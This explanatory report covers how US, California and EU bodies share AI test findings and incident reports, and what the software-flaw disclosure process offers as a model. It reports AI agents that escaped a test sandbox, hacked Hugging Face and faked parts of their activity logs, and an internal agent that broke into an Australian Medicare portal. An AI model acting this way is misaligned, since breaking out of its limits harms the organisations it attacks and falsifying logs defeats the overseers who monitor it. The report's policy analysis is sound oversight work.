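The clearinghouse shares information about software flaws that AI models find, rather than about the models themselves. A prompt that defeats a model's safeguards might not count as a software flaw, and a score on a virology test would not. The clearinghouse could still help agencies, including those outside the intelligence community, with a large and growing class of findings.

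How well it does so depends on decisions that the order leaves to the people running it, such as who may see a flaw before a patch exists. If they tell only the maker, a hospital that uses the program would not know to disconnect it in the meantime, but telling every member makes the flaw more likely to reach an attacker. A record of unrepaired flaws would also be valuable to steal, and the Congressional Research Service lists the concentration of sensitive data in federal systems among the order's risks.

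The clearinghouse's funding was also uncertain at the outset, because the Treasury had not specifically requested money for it for the 2027 financial year and the order relies on existing budgets. Checking thousands of reports would require skilled staff, so a shortage of money would probably make the checks slow or shallow.

### How CAISI stopped publishing

The first sign of tighter control came before the executive order. On 11 May 2026, the Commerce Department's announcement of its agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI was missing from its website. The link led to an error message and later to CAISI's home page. Neither the department nor the White House immediately gave Reuters an explanation (*Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*, 2026).

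The Wall Street Journal later reported that White House officials had told CAISI to take the announcement down while they completed the order. The same story, republished by Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, is the main source for the halt to publication. It reported that officials including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to stop issuing public assessments of models while agencies carried out the order. CAISI was still testing models and coordinating with other agencies.

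The Journal cited unnamed people familiar with the matter. A White House spokeswoman praised Cairncross and said many agencies contributed to the President's AI policy, but her quoted statement did not address the halt. The claim about the deleted announcement fits what Reuters saw on the website, and the claim about publication fits the Associated Press's November report that the centre had stopped releasing its research. The reasons for the halt are less certain, because the sources seem to have included people on one side of a dispute within the administration. Some officials were upset with Cairncross and thought the order had given a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

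Deleting the announcement did not necessarily end the agreements. Neither news organisation reported that the companies or CAISI had withdrawn from them.

Reports give different dates for the end of publication, mainly because they refer to different events:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11 May | Reuters found that the announcement of the three agreements had disappeared |
| By 10 June | News organisations reported that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing model assessments |
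| August | Members of Congress began asking why the public reports had stopped |
| 16 October | CAISI, the NSA and CISA published joint guidance on incidents |
| 8 November | The Associated Press reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research |

The halt began by early June, not in August, since Hsiao (2026) reported it on 10 June in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*. The October guidance also shows that the halt was narrower than the Associated Press's wording suggests. CAISI could still publish advice on good practice, but its assessments of particular models stayed inside the government.

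The original instruction to halt the reports was meant to last while agencies carried out the executive order. The agencies finished the testing framework by early August, but the reports had not resumed three months later. Officials may consider the order unfinished until testing is under way, or they may have extended the halt for other reasons.

The halt affects agencies as well as the public. A city's technology office, or a federal agency with few cleared staff, could previously read an assessment online. Now it has to find out that the assessment exists and persuade CAISI to share it.

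### The memorandum that leaves CAISI out

President Trump issued National Security Presidential Memorandum-11 three days after the executive order. It directs defence and intelligence agencies to adopt advanced AI faster and to make the best models widely available to their staff. The Journal reported that the memorandum's section on AI threats names security officials but not CAISI.

The memorandum also directs the secretaries of Defense and Energy, the DNI and the NSA director to work with companies on protecting data centres and advanced AI technology. According to the Congressional Research Service, this work could include information sharing and joint testing. The directive gives the Energy Department and the DNI a connection to developers that the executive order's section on testing does not mention.

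CAISI keeps its existing agreements and its place in TRAINS even though the memorandum leaves it out. But if a company and the NSA test a model together under the memorandum, CAISI has no stated right to the result, so two government teams could examine the same model without knowing each other's findings.

### The unpublished framework

The White House announced on 3 August that it had completed the voluntary testing framework. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reported that the White House had not disclosed the document, the measures it would use or when companies would start. Five Democratic senators asked for a public framework the same day. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026). The National Cyber Director's office later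 declined to produce key documents in a freedom-of-information case, according to a letter described in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (The Information).

Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* cites a Politico report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had reviewed a draft and sent joint comments. The companies asked to continue A/B testing, in which a developer compares two versions of a product, without government interference during development. The White House reportedly agreed.

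The framework also reportedly excludes open models, which anyone can download and run. The practical reason is that early access means little once everyone has the model. But a developer could still offer an open model for testing before release, the last point at which anyone can prevent its spread. If the report is correct, the government would need another way to learn about such models. CAISI can test them after release, as it did with DeepSeek's.

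In August the White House was still settling what NIST and CISA would do in the evaluations, even though the framework was finished. This leaves open who will run the benchmark tests. The NSA could run them itself, in which case CAISI would have to ask for the results. Or CAISI could use its experience to run them in its classified settings and send the scores to the NSA.

### Reports of incidents

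Another channel opened on 16 October, when CAISI, the NSA and CISA issued NIST's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). "Super intelligence" here means AI. President Trump had ordered agencies on 29 September to use the new term in their official communications, according to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026). CAISI therefore became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). NIST and NSA (2026) used the new name when they issued the guidance, before the Associated Press reported it in November.

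Under the guidance, organisations that train or test highly capable AI agents should report "control incidents" to the government. In these incidents, an agent takes significant actions without instruction and breaks through the limits its operator set. A company should first make any legally required reports, for instance to CISA or the police. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the company should then voluntarily send details to CAISI and the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center. Near-misses count too, so a company might report an agent that found a way out of its test environment, even if nobody yet knows whether the agent would use it.

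The definition excludes actions that an attacker caused. In the invented attack on the coding model, hackers planted the instructions that made it write damaged code, so the agencies would not call it a control incident. It would still be a cybersecurity incident, which a company might have to report to CISA. The distinction helps investigators because an agent that ignores its operator needs a different remedy from one that obeys a hacker. A company often won't know at first which has happened, so the safest course would be to tell all three agencies.

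This arrangement gives CAISI and the NSA the same report at the same time, so neither depends on the other to pass it on. But reporting is voluntary, and companies with the most embarrassing incidents have the least reason to report them. NIST also plans to study what AI incident reports should contain and how organisations should share them, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

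The guidance also shows how secret tests can help the public. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, it draws on CAISI's experience of testing advanced models and their safeguards in secure conditions. For instance, it tells companies to expect that agents will often find and use mistakes in a system's configuration, without revealing which model did this or how.

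### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials that coordinates federal AI policy and reports to him and his chief of staff. The Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, chairs it. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* names three vice chairs, from the Federal Trade Commission, the Defense Department and the government's personnel office. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, whose department leads the clearinghouse, is also a member (Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*).

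The Force has 120 days to send the President a report on AI's risks and the government's role, which makes it due on 1 February 2027 if counted from the announcement. At its first meeting, in mid-October, it reportedly adopted a charter and asked the President's science advisers to examine three areas. RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026) lists them as cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other dual-use risks, and the control of models. These areas are broader than the scope of Executive Order 14409, which covers little besides hacking.

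Under its reported charter, the Force is to consider whether the law should require AI companies to report security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to bypass their safeguards. Such a requirement would give the government reports that companies now have good reason to withhold, but it would not by itself determine which agencies received them.

A chair who is also the DNI could help connect the intelligence agencies with the rest of government. He can tell the NSA to send a finding to an agency outside the intelligence community if the law allows it and the readers have the necessary clearances. His directives do not bind CAISI, so he would have to persuade it.

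CAISI has no permanent leader, and NIST's director is its acting head. Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. This worries critics who want CAISI's findings to be independent. The arrangement could speed up sharing, because White House staff can ask any agency for help, but it could also make sharing depend on which officials happen to talk to each other.

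Most recently, members of the Force met on 3 December with six companies that had signed a voluntary accord with the President in September. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the dates they set. Each company agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December and to have minimum internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. The auditors could become an important source of findings, but none of the milestones CNA lists requires a company to give its auditor's results to an agency.

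The White House's statement on that meeting also repeated a government assessment about cryptography, the mathematics that protects messages and payments. The assessment concluded that recent discoveries by AI companies "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". The statement gives banks and other agencies this conclusion without the evidence. That may be enough for a bank that only wants to know whether to replace its systems this month. An agency protecting information that must stay secret for decades would need to see the analysis, because a threat can be serious without being immediate or widespread.

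### Who tests, who decides and who receives

The table maps these channels as they stood in December 2026. A question mark means that the sources above do not establish the link.

| Finding | Who tests or reports | Who decides | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result of a CAISI model test | CAISI, sometimes with TRAINS members | The developer decides on repairs; who decides on wider sharing (?) | The developer; TRAINS members that took part; other agencies (?) |
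| Result on the classified hacking benchmark | NSA, CISA or CAISI (?) | The NSA director, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the President's science assistant and CISA | Developers and researchers "as appropriate", but which ones (?); other agencies (?) |
| Flaw in ordinary software | The clearinghouse, and companies that volunteer | The Treasury leads; who ranks the flaws (?) | Users, once a patch exists; before that (?) |
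| Incident involving an AI agent | The company that trains or tests the agent | The company, unless the law requires a report | CISA or the police where the law requires it; CAISI and the NSA if the company volunteers; other agencies (?) |
| Audit under the September accord | An auditor whom the company hires | A committee of the company's board reviews compliance | Agencies (?) |

Some of these links may work well in private. Officials who meet monthly in a taskforce can pass on a warning without a published procedure, and agencies may have signed agreements they have not announced. The uncertainty about these links matters more to an agency that has no regular contact with the testers.

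The health department, for example, helps hospitals prepare for cyberattacks. If a new model scored very highly on the classified benchmark, the department would want to warn hospitals to repair their systems before the model's release. If the NSA treated its report on the model as intelligence, the Energy Department's intelligence office could at least search for it under ICD 501. The health department's staff cannot search for it, so they would depend on someone at the NSA, CISA or CAISI thinking to tell them.

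## How do California and the European Union share incident reports without publishing them?

California and the European Union (EU) both require developers of the most powerful AI models to report serious incidents to a government office. The office keeps the reports confidential but may pass them to other authorities. The US federal channel for such reports is voluntary. The California and EU laws both set a high threshold for reporting, and neither clearly covered the best-known incidents of 2026, in which AI agents broke into outside organisations' computers without physically hurting anyone. One of those agents entered an Australian government website in June, and the government heard about it 12 weeks later.

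### What California requires companies to report

Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, took effect on 1 January 2026. The text, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), applies to "frontier developers", meaning companies that have used, or intend to use, more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model. They must report any "critical safety incident", which the law defines as one of four things:

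- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works), or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a "catastrophic risk" that has come about;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deception against its developer to defeat the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

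A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will help kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also give expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade its developer's or user's control. A break-in by an AI agent that cost a company $10 million would be far too small to qualify.

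The fourth category is the only one that does not require actual harm. It excludes deception during a test designed to bring out that behaviour. The exclusion mattered in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the exclusion covers only tests designed to bring out deception, and OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack.

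On 10 August an official from the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which receives the reports, told a legislative hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold". Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, also reported that a later investigation by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. That looks like deception aimed at the developer's monitoring, so one could reasonably argue that the fourth category applied. OpenAI could reply that agents cheating on a test did not materially increase the risk of a catastrophe.

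Most test results are not incidents, and SB 53 deals with them separately. If a developer discovers before release that its model gives expert help with a pathogen, nobody has been harmed and the developer has nothing to report under these four categories. However, developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a model. They may redact these to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must keep the full version for five years. They must also send Cal OES a confidential summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, so the state can learn of dangers in unreleased models.

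### Who sees a report in California

A developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to Cal OES. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public can also report incidents through the confidential portal described in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*.

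The form is short and asks for the date, why the incident qualifies, a plain description, and whether the developer was using the model internally. Cal OES could therefore learn what happened without receiving the evidence or the method. A developer that later learns more may amend its report but does not have to. The state can fine large developers up to $1 million for failing to report. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty but are not subject to the penalty.

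Cal OES or the state's Attorney General may send incident reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or "appropriate state agencies". They must first "strongly consider" any risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity or national security. Confidentiality alone does not make a report classified, so Cal OES could send one to CAISI or a state water regulator without checking anyone's clearance.

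But the law permits this sharing without requiring it. An agency cannot search for reports, demand one by a deadline or appeal a refusal, all of which an intelligence analyst can do under ICD 501. The list of recipients leaves out other states, foreign governments and the organisations that an AI agent has attacked. The sharing provision also does not mention the quarterly summaries on internal use, which Cal OES must restrict to staff with "a specific need to know".

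Incident reports, quarterly summaries and whistleblowers' reports are all exempt from the California Public Records Act, which lets people request state documents. Legislators explained that disclosure could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. The exemption applies even to a harmless report about a problem the company has already fixed. Because the exemption is a state rule, a federal agency that received a copy of a report from Cal OES would need an exemption under the Freedom of Information Act to withhold it.

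Starting on 1 January 2027, Cal OES must send the Legislature and Governor a yearly report with "anonymized and aggregated information" about the incidents it has reviewed. Anonymity will be difficult because so few companies train models of this size. If the report mentioned a loss of control that injured a factory worker, anyone who had read about the accident could name the developer. Cal OES might avoid this by publishing little more than a count of incidents.

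That count could be zero. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, chair of the committee that held the August hearing, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. No incident report under the law appears to have become public by early December 2026, though developers may have filed some confidentially.

SB 53 also lets Cal OES accept compliance with a federal standard instead, if that standard is at least roughly as strict and is meant to address catastrophic risk. The federal standard need not require a report to California, so the state might not get its own copy. But a company that chose this route and failed to meet the federal standard would be violating California law. Cal OES could therefore make voluntary federal guidance binding on companies that opted into it.

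### What the EU requires

The EU's AI Act applies its incident-reporting duty to general-purpose models "with systemic risk", roughly the most capable models that can do many kinds of task. Under Article 55, in AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), their developers must report serious incidents and possible remedies to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. They must also tell national authorities "as appropriate". A serious incident is one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to:

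- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The EU's definition is broader than California's in some respects. An agent that copied thousands of European patients' records might breach their right to data protection even if nobody was injured and the damage fell far below $1 billion. But the Act has no equivalent of California's fourth category, so a model that deceived its developer without harming anyone would not clearly qualify.

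Article 55 requires reports "without undue delay" but sets no number of days. Under the voluntary code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025, signatories such as OpenAI agree to send a first report within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for most other serious harm.

Lawyers disagree about whether these rules apply to the hacks of summer 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying Euronews reporting. One difficulty is the definition of harm. Another is that the Act generally excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and at least one model in the Hugging Face attack was unreleased. The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions. A regulator might argue that a test met this description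 once the agents reached another company's servers, but the Act's definition of real-world testing covers planned trials rather than escapes.

Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, an article on a training company's website, reports that OpenAI sent a report even though it may not have had to. Developers have some reason to file such reports, since filing one is less trouble than a dispute with the regulator, but they can stop at any time.

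### Confidentiality under Article 78

Article 78 of the AI Act governs what officials may do with the reports. It binds the Commission, national authorities and anyone else involved in applying the Act, which would include an outside expert the AI Office hired to examine a model. The list of what they must protect in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 78* begins with intellectual property and trade secrets, including source code. The European Commission's *Recital 167*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, adds public and national security, the integrity of legal proceedings and classified information.

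These duties restrict disclosure, but Article 78 preserves authorities' rights and obligations to exchange information and issue warnings, including across borders. If the AI Office received a report of an attack on hospital software, it could alert authorities in France and Poland without giving them the developer's source code.

If police, border or asylum authorities use certain high-risk AI systems and disclosing confidential information would endanger public or national security, national authorities must first consult the authority that supplied it. The rule resembles the ORCON marking on US intelligence reports but is weaker, because ORCON requires the originating agency's consent. The rule would rarely apply to an incident involving a general-purpose model.

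Under the final paragraph of *Article 78*, the Commission and EU countries may also exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU if they have a confidentiality arrangement with the other country that guarantees adequate protection. California's law has no such provision for foreign regulators.

An analysis on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argued that Article 78 looks balanced but in practice favours companies that want to keep information from regulators. It proposed giving regulators access on "confidential but enforceable terms". The AI Office gained powers a year after the analysis appeared, and whether the criticism is fair depends largely on how the office uses them.

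The Act does not require a yearly public summary of incidents involving general-purpose models. People can request documents from the Commission under the EU's general access law, but the Commission can refuse if disclosure would harm commercial interests or an investigation, unless a stronger public interest favours release. A journalist could make that public-interest argument for a particular report under EU law, but not under California's exemption.

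### The Commission's first questions

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate general-purpose models, order corrective steps and impose fines (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). Fines for developers of these models can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

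The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. One set concerned security, outside testing and how models are monitored after release. If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself.

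On 6 November the European Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic more specific questions. Henna Virkkunen, its executive vice-president for technology, said in an interview reported by ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) that the companies had been filing incident reports, but the AI Office lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. So it wanted to know how many incidents had occurred, and which were in Europe. She added that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing.

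Her account is the best available evidence that the European channel is in use, but it also suggests that confidential reports alone did not keep the regulator informed, even with fines available. Ten days later, the AI Office briefed the Act's advisory forum on enforcement and recent incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). Virkkunen said that information requests were the first step and that investigations could follow.

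| | California | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Death, injury or catastrophic harm in specified cases, or dangerous deception of the developer | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disrupted infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations |
| Deadline | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | "Without undue delay"; two to 15 days under the voluntary code |
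| Recipients | Cal OES; police or another authority in an emergency | The AI Office, and national authorities as appropriate |
| Onward sharing | State agencies, the Legislature, the Governor and the federal government, at officials' discretion | Authorities across the EU, and foreign regulators with a confidentiality arrangement |
| What the public learns | Anonymised totals, from 2027 | No required summary; individual requests possible |

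### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 OpenAI assigned an internal agent to research medical spending. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next, using almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the Australian government later gave to parliament. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. This happened early on 19 June in eastern Australia, when it was still 18 June in California.

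OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past agent runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address for security tips from the public. The agency noticed the email a day and a half later. The Prime Minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator did not hear about the breach for nine days.

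Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach later that month and criticised OpenAI's delay. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records (Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026)).

SB 53 almost certainly did not require a report. Nobody died or was injured, and reading files on a statistics portal does far less than $1 billion in damage. The agent got past Medicare's security, but nothing in the published account suggests that it deceived OpenAI, so the fourth category would not apply either.

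The EU definition probably did not cover the breach, for similar reasons. The portal kept working and the agent apparently took no personal data, so there is little basis for claiming a breach of fundamental-rights obligations. The agent was also internal, and the website was outside the EU. The Commission has a somewhat better argument under the code's five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches, but the code is voluntary and cannot expand what the Act covers.

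If both laws had covered the breach, and OpenAI had discovered it on 12 August, the deadlines would have been:

| Rule | Time allowed | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice, serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | 17 August |
| California, SB 53 | 15 days | 27 August |
| AI Act, Article 55 | "Without undue delay" | No fixed date |
| What OpenAI did | 29 days | 10 September |

Even a timely report might not have helped Australia, because these deadlines apply to reports to Cal OES and the AI Office. Neither law's incident-reporting rules require a developer whose agent attacks an organisation to notify that organisation. Cal OES could have sent the report to the US federal government, which could have told the Australian government. The AI Office could have contacted an Australian regulator directly if the two had a confidentiality arrangement. Each step would have depended on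 an official choosing to act, while the flaw in the portal stayed open.

Both deadlines also run from discovery, so they don't limit how long an incident can go unnoticed. Almost eight weeks passed between the breach and OpenAI's record of it. OpenAI has since asked California to require companies to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass a third party's security and compromise its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. Such monitoring might have detected the Medicare agent in June.

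### Proposals to widen California's law

In September 2026, Newsom asked state agencies how to extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents" (CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). Their recommendations, released in November, would expand the incidents that companies must report and cut the reporting deadline from 15 days to 48 hours (CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*). If the 48 hours were counted from the same date as the 15 days, OpenAI would have had to report the Medicare breach by 14 August.

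A shorter deadline can make reports vaguer. After two days a company may know only that an agent reached a server it should not have, and Cal OES would have to sort through many such reports to find the urgent ones. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, treats how to sort them as one of the state's main early decisions. It also calls on California to ensure that enough information about serious incidents reaches the government.

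The November recommendations also call for independent organisations to test models and give state regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Regulators would then rely less on developers' own accounts of what went wrong. The recommendations are not binding without legislation, and legislators could not introduce new bills until they returned to Sacramento on 7 December.

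## What do software flaws and pathogen research show about limited sharing?

Governments had to decide who should learn dangerous technical facts long before AI models could find software flaws or give advice on viruses. Since 2010 US agencies have had a process, with fixed members and deadlines, for deciding whether to tell a software maker about a flaw in its product or keep the flaw secret and use it for spying. Biology had no comparable process in 2011, when two laboratories made bird-flu viruses that could spread through the air between ferrets. US officials wanted the journals to publish the conclusions and give the details only to people who needed them. They never found a way to share the details selectively, and the journals eventually published both papers in full.

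### How agencies decide whether to reveal a software flaw

A zero-day is a software flaw that the maker does not know about and so has not fixed. An agency that finds one in a firewall could use it to read a foreign ministry's email. If the agency told the maker instead, a patch would protect American hospitals that use the same firewall, but it would also lock the agency out of the ministry.

The Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP) exists to settle such conflicts. ("Equities" is government jargon for agencies' competing interests.) Its existence remained secret until 2014, according to Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*. That year researchers discovered Heartbleed, a serious flaw in software that encrypts web traffic, and Bloomberg News reported that the NSA had known about it for at least two years. ODNI denied this and supported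 its denial by revealing that the government had a formal process that favoured disclosure.

The current rules are in a charter dated 15 November 2017, *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process*. Its Equities Review Board has members from the departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, Justice, State and the Treasury, and from the CIA, ODNI and the White House budget office. The Defense Department's representatives include the NSA and Cyber Command, the military's hacking force. A National Security Council official directs the process, and the NSA serves as its secretariat.

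An agency must submit any newly discovered flaw that is not publicly known, unless an exception applies. The dates below are for a hypothetical case in which the NSA submits the firewall flaw on Monday 1 March 2027, another agency objects to the NSA's recommendation, and the board next meets on 31 March.

| Step | Who acts | Time allowed | Latest date in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notifying the other agencies | Secretariat | 1 business day | 2 March |
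| Agreeing or objecting | Agencies with an interest in the flaw | 5 business days | 9 March |
| Looking for a consensus | The agencies that disagree | 7 business days | 18 March |
| Deciding, by majority vote if necessary | Equities Review Board | No deadline; it meets monthly | 31 March |
| Telling the maker, if the board chooses disclosure | The agency that submitted the flaw | 7 business days where possible | 9 April |

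The maker would hear about the flaw almost six weeks after the NSA submitted it, or later if an agency that lost the vote appealed to more senior officials. If the board decides to keep a flaw secret, it must reconsider every year until the flaw becomes public or someone repairs it. The process moves faster if there is evidence that criminals or a foreign power are using the flaw. Under the original 2010 charter, members then had one business day to decide whether to disclose it.

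### What the board weighs

The charter groups the board's questions under four headings. Under the first, defense, the board considers how widely people use the product, how likely an attacker is to find the flaw, how much harm an attack could do, and whether users would install a patch. Under the second, it considers how useful the flaw is for intelligence, police or military work, and whether the agency has another way to get the same information. The other two cover the government's relations with companies and with foreign partners, either of which could suffer if people learned that the government had kept the flaw secret.

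In the firewall case, Homeland Security could point to the number of hospitals at risk, and the NSA might reply that the ministry's email is its only source on an arms deal. No formula exists for weighing the risk to hospitals against the value of the intelligence. Katie Moussouris, a former Microsoft security strategist, told Zero Day that even software makers struggle to estimate the risk from a flaw, because they don't know how many other companies have built the faulty code into medical devices or bank machines.

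The charter favors the public's interest in security in close cases. The board must put that interest first unless there is a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using the flaw for lawful intelligence, law enforcement or national security purposes. The agency that wants secrecy therefore has to justify it, much as an intelligence agency refusing a colleague's request under ICD 501 must show that the risk of sharing significantly outweighs the need.

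The board can also choose options between full disclosure and silence. It can tell certain organisations how to protect themselves without describing the flaw, inform US and allied agencies at a classified level, limit how the government uses the flaw, or alert the maker indirectly. In the firewall case, the board could advise hospitals to switch off a remote-login feature while the NSA kept its access. As with a tearline, a clever reader might work out from the advice where the flaw is.

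### Flaws that escape review

Agencies sometimes get software flaws from private sellers or foreign governments under agreements that forbid disclosure, and these flaws skip the normal review. Zero Day explains that sellers usually want such agreements so they can sell the same flaw to other customers. The exception therefore covers flaws that other buyers may already have, and keeping those secret is the most dangerous for the public.

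An agency can also buy the use of a flaw without learning how it works. In 2016 the FBI paid an outside party to unlock an iPhone used by one of the San Bernardino shooters. It then said it could not submit the flaw for review because it had not bought the technical details.

The same problem could arise with AI findings. If a testing company showed an agency that it could defeat a model's safeguards but kept its method under a nondisclosure agreement, the agency would know about the danger but couldn't warn anyone in useful detail. The agency has the most bargaining power before it signs, when it can still insist on the right to tell the developer and other agencies.

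### The published numbers

For years the government said that it disclosed more than 90 percent of the flaws it reviewed, without giving the number. When it published the 2017 charter, Rob Joyce, then the White House cybersecurity coordinator, said in *Improving and Making the Vulnerability Equities Process Transparent is the Right Thing* that an annual report would provide figures and disprove claims of "massive stockpiles".

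Congress later made some reporting mandatory. The U.S. Code's *War and National Defense* title requires the DNI to tell the congressional intelligence committees each year how many flaws agencies submitted, disclosed and excluded from review. The report is classified, but it must include an unclassified appendix giving the number disclosed and the number that makers are known to have patched. Since 2022, the law has also required the DNI to publish the appendix.

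The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* is three short paragraphs long. Agencies disclosed 39 flaws in fiscal year 2023. Of these, 29 were new submissions and ten were flaws from earlier years that the board had reconsidered. The number patched is "unknown" because the intelligence agencies do not collect that information.

Nobody outside government can check the 90 percent claim without the number of flaws submitted, but the figures allow a rough test. If agencies disclosed 90 percent of new submissions that year, the 29 disclosures imply about 32 submissions and three flaws withheld. At that rate, the ten older flaws released that year would have taken more than three years to accumulate. The board may have been clearing a backlog, or it may have been withholding more than one flaw in ten. The percentage also doesn't measure how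 serious the flaws are, so the board could disclose nine minor flaws, withhold one that opens every phone of a popular make, and still report 90 percent.

The missing patch figure also matters because disclosing a flaw protects people only if the maker writes a patch and users install it. An agency that never checks whether this happened cannot tell whether giving up the flaw did any good.

### The critics and the government's replies

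The process was strong on paper, but agencies did not always use it. Michael Daniel, President Obama's former cybersecurity adviser, told Zero Day that between 2010 and 2013 only the NSA was reviewing flaws, and that it did so internally rather than through the full board. When the government released the first charter in 2016, after a lawsuit, civil liberties groups objected that every participant was a government agency and that no one outside those agencies supervised them.

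EFF, a digital-rights group, noted that scrutiny of the process had increased after a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published powerful government hacking tools. One of those tools, released in April 2017, helped the WannaCry attack spread to British hospitals a month later. Microsoft had already issued a patch, but many organisations had not installed it.

Joyce replied that disclosing every flaw would be "tantamount to unilateral disarmament", since criminals and hostile states would keep looking for their own. He knew of no country that disclosed everything. He also argued that the flaws the US government finds are probably not the ones its adversaries use, so disclosing them would fix few of the flaws those adversaries use.

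That last claim depends on how often two parties discover the same flaw. Zero Day cites a 2017 study by RAND, a research organisation, which found that flaws in one set typically lasted about seven years before they were disclosed or accidentally fixed. The study also estimated that outsiders discovered about 5.7 percent of the flaws within a year. If that annual rate stayed constant, an agency that kept a flaw for five years would face about a one-in-four chance that someone else had found it. These figures support Joyce's argument for flaws that an agency keeps briefly, but much less for those it keeps for years.

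The government's replies to complaints about accountability have been weaker. Senator Ron Wyden's office says that even the classified reports do not give the committees enough information for proper oversight, and that the public cannot learn how often agencies that hack outvote agencies that defend. By early 2025 ODNI had published only the 2023 appendix, although Zero Day reported that the requirement dated from 2018. Just Security's *What the White House Needs to Disclose about its Process* argued in 2017 that the process needed legislation. Congress has since written only the reporting duties into law, so a President can still change the criteria or the preference for disclosure, provided the intelligence committees are told.

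### What the process offers for AI findings

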